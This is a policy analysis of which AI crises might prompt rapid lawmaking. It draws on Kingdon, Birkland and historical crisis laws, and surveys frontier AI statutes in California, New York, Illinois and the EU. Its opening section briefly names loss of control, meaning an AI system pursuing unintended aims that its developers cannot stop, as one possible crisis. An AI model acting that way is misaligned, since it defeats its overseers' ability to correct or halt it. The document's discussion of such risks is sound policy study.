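# Which AI crises could prompt rapid government action, and what proposals would fit them

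## How can a crisis lead to a new law?

Governments have begun to regulate advanced artificial intelligence, but slowly and unevenly. Bills stall, lobbying weakens them, and legislators turn to other things. A crisis can speed up this process. It is an event, or a credible warning of one, that makes leaders feel they must act within days or months. An AI crisis might be a cyberattack carried out by an AI system, a financial crash made worse by automated trading, or a loss of control, in which a system pursues aims its developer and operator did not intend and they cannot promptly stop it. Political scientists have studied crises and lawmaking since the 1980s, mostly through events such as oil spills, earthquakes and epidemics. Much of their work examines how public attention can arrive overnight while a usable law may take years to work out.

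### Kingdon's three streams

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, gave one of the most widely used accounts of that gap in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which examined the US federal government. Kingdon argued that policymaking follows no fixed order, including the textbook one in which leaders notice a problem, civil servants draw up options, and the leaders pick the best one. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes his alternative as three separate "streams" that only sometimes meet.

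The problem stream is the long list of problems competing for policymakers' attention, only a few of which get serious consideration. The policy stream consists of proposals that researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest groups circulate and revise, often for years and often with some other problem in mind. The politics stream is the willingness to act, which depends on the national mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office. A law becomes possible when a recognised problem, an available proposal and political will coincide. Kingdon called that short period a policy window, and most windows close unused. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the idea to a 1972 "garbage can" model of organisations, in which people who already have a solution look for a problem it might solve.

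If attention is brief and drafting is slow, most of the drafting has to happen before the crisis. Drafting also includes what Kingdon called "softening," in which specialists gradually revise a proposal until it is acceptable. They ask whether it would work and fit their values, what it would cost, whether the public would tolerate it, and whether elected officials might take it up.

Some proposals for regulating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have dropped out of US state bills, while others have failed in one state and later passed in another. California's SB 1047 included a duty to be able to shut a model down completely, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found no such duty in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.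 Legislators in California and New York each wrote mandatory outside audits into a bill and then removed them, but Illinois enacted them in 2026.

Cairney and Zahariadis also take from Kingdon the idea that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists. On this view, a ready proposal matters well before the vote because it gives officials a reason to keep paying attention to the problem. Policy entrepreneurs connect the problem to a solution. They are politicians or interest-group leaders who put their time and reputation behind a proposal they favour. Kingdon writes that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". The American system suits them because they can attach their proposal to another bill already moving through Congress. Political obstacles are often smaller in Britain, where one party can dominate Parliament.

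One criticism of the framework is that researchers use the same vocabulary without agreeing on what the terms mean. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, reports this complaint and counts 334 journal articles that applied the framework between 2014 and 2022. Because the concepts are so loose, researchers can easily find three streams behind any past law. The framework is more useful for identifying what a stalled proposal still lacks than for forecasting when a window will open.

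### Birkland's focusing events

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem, but he left the term vague. Thomas Birkland, who studied natural disasters and industrial accidents, defined it more precisely in 1997. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, quotes his definition in full. A focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and that harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

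A warning shot, meaning an AI incident that does limited harm but exposes a larger danger, can qualify because the definition covers revealed danger as well as actual damage. Other AI harms fit the definition poorly. Job losses that spread across many occupations over two years are neither sudden nor concentrated, and the public will not hear of a model's misbehaviour inside its developer's offices unless someone discloses it. DeLeo and colleagues judged that even COVID-19 fell outside the definition, since experts had expected a pandemic and it struck everywhere, although it profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the press. The boundary is not sharp, though, because bad figures that accumulate within months, as in the Ebola epidemic of 2014, can affect a government much as a sudden shock does.

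Birkland wrote of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract. Many disasters lead to no change. School shootings in the United States draw intense attention but seldom produce laws. On bitterly divided subjects, each side floods the debate with its own version of the problem to crowd out the other's. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, by contrast, ended a long deadlock in Congress. Research that DeLeo and colleagues cite suggests that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for new policy, and that experience with a problem has to build up over several events. If AI follows this pattern, a law may come after a later, smaller incident rather than after the first serious one.

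An event is more powerful when it is severe or sudden. Suddenness matters because officials can more easily support action on a harm when they can say that nobody could have foreseen it. Much also depends on how people describe what happened. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after an event. After an AI-assisted attack, for example, a developer would have reason to present it as one customer's misuse, while a safety group would have reason to present it as a sign of what every comparable model can do, and these descriptions point to different laws.

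Chatham House, a London policy institute, has applied the idea to AI by drawing on the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19. It concluded that the result depended on how leaders framed the event, whether somebody had an accepted authority to decide, whether channels for action already existed, and whether the main players had compatible incentives. Crises sped up the use of existing institutions and rarely created new ones. Three hand-picked cases cannot establish a rule, but the conclusion does add to Kingdon's account. His policy stream is mostly about proposals, and a government in a hurry also needs an organisation that can carry them out.

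A new law also does not prove that anyone has learned from the disaster. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many laws passed after disasters simply give more money to existing programmes, without any assessment of whether those programmes had worked.

### Friedman and the ideas "lying around"

In the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman wrote that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change, and that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He thought the basic function of people like himself was to develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them available until the impossible became inevitable. Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Milton Friedman on the Import of Crises* (2023), which reprints the passage, presents it as a lesson to his disciples in promoting free-market policy. That unfriendly reading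 is partly fair, because the ideas Friedman describes need not be good or have much to do with the crisis.

Friedman's version also leaves out Kingdon's requirements that an idea go through softening and that officials want to adopt it. Kingdon similarly distrusted the phrase "an idea whose time has come" because it hides the conditions that somebody has to satisfy first.

In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the essayist gabsherm applies the argument to AI, claiming that the content of crisis legislation comes almost entirely from proposals already written and people already trusted. The examples include the 2008 bank rescue and the 2001 PATRIOT Act. The essay offers this as a hypothesis, and testing it properly would require examining improvised laws and prepared proposals that went nowhere. In each of the essay's examples, the law grew out of relationships inside government, which an outside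 advocacy group with a good draft does not automatically have. Industry is better placed (gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists on AI), so some of the proposals available after an AI disaster will be industry's.

A ready-made proposal, such as a draft bill that a think tank published before the crisis, may still be unusable. To put it into effect, officials need a legal text, a responsible body, staff, money, and a trigger, which is the condition that must be met before they may use the powers in the bill. Someone must be able to check whether that condition has been met. "When a model becomes dangerous" is a poor trigger because experts may disagree during a crisis about whether the model is dangerous.

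### Three things a government can do quickly

A government can usually respond to a crisis faster by using a power it already has than by passing a new law. On 12 June 2026, according to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two models from the AI company Anthropic. This did not require a vote in Congress. But the existing statute limits what the government can do with such a power. Legislators wrote export law to control who may receive a technology, which is a separate question from whether the technology is safe when Americans use it.

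Passing a law takes longer, but a legislature can create new duties, penalties and offices. Even a law that passes quickly may not take effect until much later. New York's legislature approved its frontier AI law in June 2025, and the law takes effect in January 2027. A law passed in response to a crisis may therefore do nothing about it for a year and a half, unless its drafters give some provisions an earlier effective date.

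The remaining option is an inquiry. Leaders often choose one to respond without committing themselves, and it can be a way to let a subject drop. An inquiry can also add proposals to the policy stream. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he commissioned a report on frontier AI policy, which appeared in June 2025. That September, a year after the veto, he signed a new bill that put elements of the report into law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

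### Frontier AI law in December 2026

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and it protects whistleblowers. California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, ordinarily within 15 days.

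Governor Kathy Hochul first signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must then report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. Fines run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the journalist 張 reported in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (2026) when the state opened its register of developers on 10 November.

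Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) reports that the law sets the same 72-hour and 24-hour limits. The requirements for disclosure to the state and whistleblower protection take effect on 1 January 2027, and those for published frameworks and annual independent audits on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

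The European Union enacted its AI Act in June 2024. As adopted, Article 113 applied the duties on makers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 and the fines for breaking them from 2 August 2026. CSIS finds that the European rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any of the US state laws, and they include a power over model recalls. The United States has no federal counterpart. 張 found that, as of 4 November 2026, the current Congress had enacted no law setting general rules for private AI systems, and the frontier AI bills before it are still pending.

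The three state laws would give officials a good deal of information about an AI accident, but they don't require anyone to shut a model down. The public may learn little about the accident. New York exempts incident reports from its freedom-of-information law, and the new state office will publish only anonymised totals, beginning in 2028. The state could therefore learn of an incident within three days, but the incident might never become a focusing event in Birkland's sense because voters would not know about it.

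The remaining questions are which AI crises in the coming years could push governments to act within days or months, and which proposals could be ready by then in a form officials could carry out.

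## When have past disasters produced fast laws, and when none?

Legislatures have sometimes passed a major law within a month of a disaster, and have passed nothing after others just as bad. Comparing these cases requires knowing when each disaster happened, when any law passed, and also where the law's text came from, because it is hard to tell from a law itself whether officials wrote it years earlier or over a weekend.

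### The Emergency Banking Act of 1933

American banks had been failing for years when the governor of Michigan closed every bank in his state on 14 February 1933, hoping to prevent the collapse of a large Detroit trust company. The closure convinced depositors elsewhere that their banks were unsafe. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009) shows that the cash held by the public grew by more than 30 per cent in the four weeks to 8 March.

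Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March 1933 and shut the whole banking system by proclamation. Silber dates the proclamation to Sunday 5 March, while the US Government Printing Office's *Presidential Proclamations, Federal Legislation, Executive Orders, Regulations, and other Documents* (1933) lists it under 6 March, the day the closure began. Congress received the Emergency Banking Act on 9 March and passed it that evening, and Roosevelt signed it the same day. According to Greene's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*, many members had no chance to read the bill before the vote.

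Greene credits the text to Treasury staff who worked under Roosevelt's predecessor, Herbert Hoover, which is right for part of it. Awalt, the acting comptroller of the currency, who supervised the national banks, gave a more exact account in *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* (1969). He traced two of the Act's five titles to drafts already in his office. Title II let the government put a conservator in charge of a troubled national bank and reorganise it. Until then, a reorganisation had needed the consent of every creditor and shareholder, so a small minority could block one. The comptroller's office had drafted a bill to fix this but locked it away because it saw no prospect of passing it.

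Title III allowed banks to raise money by issuing preferred stock. Franklin Fort, a New Jersey banker, had proposed this to Hoover in March 1932, but the comptroller at the time objected that another measure to help the banks would alarm the public. Early in 1933 the Federal Reserve Board's counsel drafted a bill anyway. Senator Carter Glass asked for a copy but never introduced it. In March the drafters of the emergency law used this text too, and added a power for the government to buy the stock. Officials from both administrations worked out the rest, including the emergency currency, between 4 and 8 March. Awalt was writing in 1958 about his own role in these events, and the official documents confirm the dates of the proclamation and the Act but not his account of what was in his safe.

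The legal basis for closing the banks was also older than the crisis. Officials relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, including wording that a government lawyer had added in 1918 with a future gold embargo in mind. Hoover's attorney general thought this authority was "a mere shoe string". Hoover would not use it unless Roosevelt agreed to call Congress, and Roosevelt would not commit before he took office. On 3 March, while a draft proclamation was ready, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lost more than $200 million in gold. The Emergency Banking Act approved the closure retroactively.

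### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz announced on 20 November 1961 that he suspected the sedative thalidomide of causing severe birth defects. President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris drug amendments nearly eleven months later, on 10 October 1962. That was not especially fast, but most Americans knew nothing about the drug until July.

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because he thought medicines cost too much. He introduced a bill in 1961, but the industry, the American Medical Association and some members of his own party opposed it. In the spring of 1962, a cardiologist, Helen Taussig, told Congress about the birth defects caused by thalidomide. Coverage stopped after a couple of news reports, according to John Swann, historian at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in the agency's *50th Anniversary of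 the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Swann writes that Kefauver and his staff then leaked the story to the *Washington Post*, presenting Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who had refused to approve the drug, as its heroine. Kefauver wanted to revive his bill, which he later said had been losing momentum, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

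Someone with a bill thus helped turn the disaster into a focusing event in the United States. Congress then moved quickly. Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress > House > Vote 226* records that the House approved the final text 347 to 0 on 4 October, although FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* puts passage by both houses on 2 October.

The law that passed differed from Kefauver's original bill. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, finds that Congress had removed most of the provisions meant to increase price competition, which was the bill's original purpose. Other parts of the law came from the administration. Theodore Ellenbogen, the health department's lawyer for drug legislation, recalled in an interview held by the National Library of Medicine (1974) that his department had considered requiring drugs to be effective well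 before Kefauver proposed it. Ellenbogen had drafted a large bill of his own, and he believed that Kefauver did his best to keep the administration from submitting it. Time magazine wrote the week after the signing that "few doctors or patients could figure out just what had been enacted." The historian who interviewed Ellenbogen thought there would probably have been no law without thalidomide.

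The new law fitted the disaster only in part. Its most important requirement was that manufacturers prove a drug effective, but thalidomide's effectiveness as a sedative was not in dispute. Kelsey had already used the existing law of 1938 to keep the drug off the American market. But the manufacturer had also sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors as a supposed clinical trial, and about 20,000 patients took them. The amendments addressed that directly by tightening supervision of trials and requiring patients' informed consent.

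The 1938 law had a similar history. In October 1937 a company sold an anti-infective drug dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. No law required the company to test the product. Bills to replace the 1906 drug law had been making little progress in Congress, and the deaths that followed got them moving. Ellenbogen recalled that the effort took three Congresses and that the section on new drugs "came in almost accidentally".

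Thalidomide had been on sale in Britain. Officials there were already discussing reform when the scandal broke, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*, a study of a later drug controversy. But Parliament did not pass the Medicines Act until 1968, and Britain relied on a voluntary scheme until the act took effect in 1971. The United States suffered far less from the drug but legislated six years sooner. It already had a bill before Congress and a senator who badly wanted to pass it.

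### Chernobyl and the two conventions of 1986

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. On 21 May the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) called for two agreements, one on giving early notice of an accident and one on helping the country where it happened. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August to draft them (IAEA, *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection*, 1986). The agency's General Conference adopted both at a special session that ended on 26 September. The early-notice agreement opened for signature the same day (IAEA, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986).

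Five months is very quick for a treaty. According to the United Nations record, the head of the agency, Hans Blix, told the General Assembly that some 60 states had already signed the conventions and that the one on notification had entered into force on 27 October.

The experts could draw on guidelines the IAEA had developed in 1983 and 1984. One set covered mutual assistance in a nuclear emergency, and another covered which events a country should report when radioactive material might cross a border. The guidelines were not binding, but they dealt with the same subjects as the two conventions. The IAEA later reproduced working drafts of both conventions alongside the final texts.

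Chatham House cites Chernobyl as a disaster that forced countries into binding conventions the Cold War had previously blocked. This is true of the 1986 conventions on warning and assistance, which gave every government with a neighbour something to gain and required none to change a reactor. States did not adopt a binding convention on how to build or run nuclear plants until 1994, eight years after the explosion.

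### The bank rescue of 2008 and the slower reforms

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. President George W. Bush signed a $700 billion rescue, the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, on 3 October, 18 days later.

Two Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, had written a memo that April called "Break the Glass", after the sign on a fire alarm. It proposed that the government buy $500 billion of mortgage-related assets from banks, and it described alternatives, including guarantees and direct investment in the banks. The memo gave the Treasury the main idea and a list of its drawbacks in advance, but it contained no bill. The Treasury sent Congress a shorter document, a three-page bill, on 20 September, after Lehman had failed. gabsherm combines these two documents when writing that the rescue grew out of a three-page proposal the Treasury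 had drafted months before the crisis.

Congress changed the three-page proposal too. Legislators objected that it gave the Treasury secretary almost unlimited discretion, and they added oversight, limits on executive pay and release of the money in instalments. The House still rejected the bill on 29 September, and share prices plunged. The version that passed four days later also carried an unrelated law on insurance cover for mental illness, which its supporters had been promoting for years. The bill defined "troubled asset" so broadly that within two weeks the Treasury was able to change its plan and announce that it would buy shares in banks, one of the options in the April memo.

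The permanent reforms took much longer. President Barack Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010, 22 months after Lehman's collapse. Much of it followed a Treasury plan of June 2009, and the idea for its new consumer agency came from an article that Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, published in 2007, before the crisis. The Basel III standards, which set how much capital banks should hold, appeared in December 2010, and regulators phased them in over most of the following decade. This slower work also produced a good example of a checkable trigger, which Chatham House describes. Regulators score the world's largest banks, and any bank above a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital.

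A US cyber security law followed a similar timetable. A commission on cyberspace published more than 80 recommendations in March 2020. That December it emerged that hackers had got into government networks through software made by SolarWinds. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, which gabsherm finds drew heavily on the commission's work. By then a ransomware attack had also shut down a major fuel pipeline, so the SolarWinds hack alone may not explain the law.

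### Christchurch and New Zealand's gun law

A gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch on 15 March 2019. The next day New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, said the gun laws would change. On 21 March her government used a power in the Arms Act to put most semi-automatic weapons in a restricted category, which stopped people from stocking up before a ban. The bill to ban them entered Parliament on 1 April and passed on 10 April by 119 votes to 1. It became law on 11 April, 27 days after the attack.

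Officials wrote the bill only after the event, as with the 2008 bank rescue, but the idea behind it was 22 years old. Sir Thomas Thorp, a retired judge, had recommended a ban on military-style semi-automatics in his 1997 review of New Zealand's gun laws. Australia had banned and bought back similar weapons after a massacre in 1996. A ban on a class of object is also fairly easy to draft. Thorp's harder proposal, a register of every firearm, had to wait for a second law in 2020.

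### Shocks that led to little or no law

The United States had faced the same question six years earlier, after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut on 14 December 2012. Lawmakers already had text to work from. Congress had banned many semi-automatic weapons from 1994 to 2004, and supporters reintroduced an updated ban within weeks. Two senators from opposite parties wrote a more modest amendment to extend background checks on buyers. Both measures failed in the Senate on 17 April 2013, when the ban received 40 votes and the background check amendment received 54 of the 60 it needed.

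New York, by contrast, passed a strict gun law one month after the shooting, and Connecticut followed in April. Congress finally passed a moderate gun law in June 2022, a month after another school massacre, in Uvalde, Texas. This fits a suggestion reported by DeLeo and colleagues that experience may have to build up over several events.

In September 2017 the credit bureau Equifax disclosed that hackers had taken personal data on more than 140 million Americans. Bills to set a national standard for protecting data and reporting breaches had been before Congress for over a decade. Members held angry hearings, but none of the bills passed. The breach did lead to a small change in federal law in May 2018, when a statute meant mainly to loosen parts of Dodd-Frank also let consumers freeze their credit files for free.

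In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware locked victims' files and demanded payment to release them. According to Chatham House, it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The British government responded by centralising its handling of cyber crises. There was very little international response, which Chatham House attributes to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism. The crisis was also short, as an independent researcher stopped the spread by the first evening by registering a web domain. Organisations that had installed an available update were safe. The attackers had used a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, and within a week senators introduced a bill on when the government must tell companies about software flaws it discovers. Congress did not pass the bill, but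 the White House published its own policy on the subject that November.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks. There was no attacker, and the company withdrew the update in little more than an hour, although repairing the machines took days. A House subcommittee questioned one of its executives in September, but Congress passed no law in response. Customers sued, and Microsoft began redesigning Windows so that a security product could not crash the whole computer. A failure at a major AI provider might look similar, with heavy disruption on one day and an obvious company to blame.

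### Do Chatham House's four factors explain the difference?

The table applies Chatham House's four factors (framing, accepted authority, existing pathways for action and compatible incentives) to the nine cases. Framing counts as strong if leaders presented the event as a shared danger rather than an isolated failure.

| Case | Time to law | Framing | Authority | Pathway | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
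| US banks, 1933 | 23 days from the Michigan closure | Strong | Weak until 4 March, then strong | Strong | Strong |
| Thalidomide, US | About 3 months from the press story | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Chernobyl | 5 months | Strong | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Bank rescue, 2008 | 18 days | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Christchurch | 27 days | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
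| Sandy Hook | No major federal law for 9 years | Disputed | Partial | Strong | Weak |
| Equifax | Free credit freezes only | Weak | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| WannaCry | No treaty | Partial | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| CrowdStrike | None | Weak | Partial | Weak | Weak |

The pattern is less neat than the table makes it look, because whoever fills in the table knows how each case ended and may be tempted to call incentives "aligned" because a law passed. Chatham House also devised the factors mainly to explain lasting international cooperation, so they were not quite designed for a national law passed in three weeks.

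Even so, preparation does not easily explain why the two shootings led to different results. American lawmakers had a finished bill and failed to pass it, while New Zealand passed a ban without having one ready. New Zealand has a single legislative chamber, and its government and main opposition party both wanted the ban. In the United States, a majority of senators voted for background checks, but the Senate's rules allowed a minority to block them. A ready-made proposal therefore does not guarantee a law, and a government that is united enough can pass a law without one. Preparation had more influence on what the laws contained. In 1933, 1962 and 1986, the drafters reused existing provisions or guidelines, some only loosely connected to the disaster.

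Framing matters most in the technology cases. Equifax and CrowdStrike each seemed to be one company's blunder, and lawsuits are a natural response to that. Thalidomide might have been treated the same way if Kefauver's staff had not presented it as a catastrophe the whole country narrowly escaped. Chatham House draws a related lesson from COVID-19, where disputes over the virus's origin and who was to blame helped prevent a joint response. It also expects responses to narrow technical crises to be easier to coordinate than responses to broad ones, since people trust the experts in charge. WannaCry supports this for emergency work but gives no reason to expect legislation, because the experts' success removed much of the pressure for it.

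Authority and incentives can also change during a crisis. Officials who could not close the banks on 3 March 1933 closed them three days later under a new president. In 2008 the House reversed its "no" vote in four days, after members saw the stock market fall in response. Few technology failures make the harm from delay so visible.

### How often does a disaster change the law?

Many famous laws followed a disaster, including the USA PATRIOT Act and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting. But a list of such laws cannot show how often disasters lead to laws, because it leaves out the disasters that led to none. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House study (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), argues that lasting international regimes have more often followed failure than foresight, and cites Chernobyl, the financial crisis and WannaCry as evidence. It includes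 COVID-19 as a cautionary tale, but no shock that people have since forgotten.

The same problem affects the claim that prepared drafts decide what a crisis law contains. Historians know about the bills in the acting comptroller's safe because Congress enacted them, but nobody has counted the drafts that were never used. The failures described above are also a biased sample, because people remember Sandy Hook and CrowdStrike partly for the change that so many expected them to bring.

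Birkland's 1997 book *After Disaster* came closer to a fair test by comparing whole classes of disaster. It used congressional hearings and news coverage to trace what followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes led to more sustained policy debate than hurricanes did, although hurricanes were a regular and costly threat. Birkland attributed this to an organised community of seismologists and engineers, who used each earthquake to argue for measures to reduce the damage from the next. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and Congress mostly discussed relief payments. Nuclear accidents set two hostile camps against each other. The comparison does not show what percentage of disasters end in legislation, and a single figure would mean little because the fields differ so much.

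The economists Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin measured how mass shootings affected gun legislation in every US state over 25 years, including the many shootings that attracted little national attention. In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in the affected state introduced about 15 per cent more gun bills. The number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions rose by about 75 per cent where Republicans controlled the legislature, while the researchers found no significant effect on the number of laws enacted where Democrats did.

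So a shock can speed up laws that do the opposite of what reformers expect. Politicians who believe that armed citizens prevent massacres saw each shooting as a reason to loosen gun restrictions. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, a government that already favours rapid development could similarly argue that defenders need more powerful models sooner.

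## Are laws made in haste worse laws?

Many lawyers and legislators think a law passed in a crisis will probably be a bad one. They worry that members may vote for a text they have not read, that the measures may have little to do with the disaster, that a badly written definition may cover the wrong targets, or that a power meant for an emergency may last for decades. Lack of time explains some of these faults, but others were already in the old drafts that legislators reused, and a longer debate would not necessarily have found them.

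### The USA PATRIOT Act

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September (Ward, *The USA PATRIOT Act*). The law widened the government's powers to wiretap and search suspects, detain immigrants and obtain records.

The Justice Department sent Congress a draft of the PATRIOT Act about a week after the September 11 attacks. It could move that fast because its lawyers had wanted many of the powers for years. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration asked for wider use of roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to another, but Congress left them out of its 1996 anti-terrorism law. Section 206 of the PATRIOT Act allowed them in intelligence investigations. Section 215 enlarged an existing power to obtain business records, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). A law professor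 recalled in *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (History News Network, 2005) that many observers saw the bill as a collection of extreme proposals that Congress had repeatedly rejected. The professor opposed the act, and this description leaves out the powers that Congress had already granted in a narrower form.

The House Judiciary Committee debated and approved its own version early in October, but a different text reached the House floor on 23 October. Sunlight Foundation's *Congress Had No Time to Read the USA PATRIOT Act* (2009) quotes John Conyers, the committee's senior Democrat, complaining that members on his side had "only two copies of the bill". The House passed it on 24 October by 357 votes to 66, and the Senate followed on 25 October. Senator Russ Feingold, who cast the Senate's only vote against the final bill, had hesitated earlier that month to accept a tight limit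 on debate, according to the Congressional Record. Rudolph Giuliani, mayor of New York at the time of the attacks, later said that Congress had given the law six weeks of intense scrutiny. Some members scrutinised the proposals for weeks, but few of them could have studied the text they finally voted on.

Because many members were uneasy, Congress attached a sunset clause, a provision that ends a power on a set date unless legislators renew it. The clause set 16 sections, including 206 and 215, to expire at the end of 2005. During the renewal debate, a senator cited 13 oversight hearings in the Senate Judiciary Committee and 12 in its House counterpart in a single year, according to the Congressional Record. Congress renewed the law in March 2006, making most of the temporary sections permanent and giving sections 206 and 215 a new expiry date.

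The number of hearings is a poor measure of what members learned. According to *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society*, the debate took place in "virtually complete darkness" because the administration revealed almost nothing about how it had used the powers. Two months after the renewal, a secret court began approving orders under section 215 that gave the National Security Agency bulk records of Americans' phone calls. The public found out in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked one of the orders.

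The government argued that all the records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations. Congress had added that word as a limit on the power during the slower renewal of 2006, not in the hurried text of 2001. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the word could not justify collection on such a scale.

Congress had meanwhile extended section 215 several times, sometimes without much care. Before the deadline at the end of 2009, the judiciary committees scheduled their first hearings for late September, according to a Federalist Society paper. The 2015 deadline had more effect. The section lapsed for a day in June, and Congress then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection and extended the remaining power. It lapsed again on 15 March 2020, when the House and Senate failed to agree on wider reforms, according to EFF, a digital rights group. The government could still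 use it in investigations that had begun before then.

Snowden, not the sunset clause, revealed the phone records programme in 2013. But because of the clause, the power would expire on a set date unless Congress renewed it, and after Snowden's disclosures, critics in Congress had the information they needed to use that deadline.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the cost of section 404

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after an accounting fraud. The House passed a bill on corporate accounting the following April after one day of debate. The Senate did not act until fraud came to light at the telecommunications company WorldCom that summer, and then debated its own bill for a week. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002.

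The best-known attack on the Act is *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005), by the Yale law professor Roberta Romano, which examined four of the Act's rules. These rules required fully independent audit committees on company boards, stopped auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audited, banned most company loans to executives, and made chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts. Romano called many of the Act's provisions "recycled ideas". Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had tried and failed to restrict auditors' consulting work less than two years before. When Enron fell, the Democrats writing the bill turned to him for advice.

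By Romano's count, 23 of the 53 senators who spoke on the bill mentioned criminal penalties, eight mentioned independent audit committees and six mentioned loans to executives. Both chambers' bills originally required companies only to disclose such loans. The ban on them came from an amendment that senators adopted without debate.

Her strongest claim is that research already showed the rules would not work and that Congress ignored it. Most of the 25 studies she listed on auditors' consulting found no link between that work and poor audits. But 13 of the 25 are dated after 2002, so legislators could not have read them in that form. The 16 studies on audit committees had mixed results, and several found less fraud or misreporting at companies whose committees were fully independent. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, accepted that the drafting was uneven but thought the Act had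 improved how companies were run. He also noted that nobody yet had conclusive data on whether the costs of some provisions exceeded their benefits.

The most expensive part of the Act was Section 404, which Romano had not singled out. It requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the checks that keep its accounts accurate, and an outside auditor to report on that assessment. The SEC expected this to cost the average company about $91,000. *Dodd-Frank* (Bainbridge, 2011) cites a 2005 survey that put the first year's cost at $7.3 million for companies with at least $700 million in publicly traded shares, and at $1.5 million for those with between $75 million and $700 million. Costs fell in the second year but remained many times higher than the SEC's estimate.

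Congress had taken the provision from a 1991 banking law, under which banks sent such reports to their examiners. Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that nobody asked whether the same rule would suit public companies of every size and type. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, puts more of the blame on the new board that oversees auditors. The statute required auditors only to "attest to and report on" the managers' assessment, as he points out in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018), but in 2004 the board adopted a standard that required a full audit of the controls.

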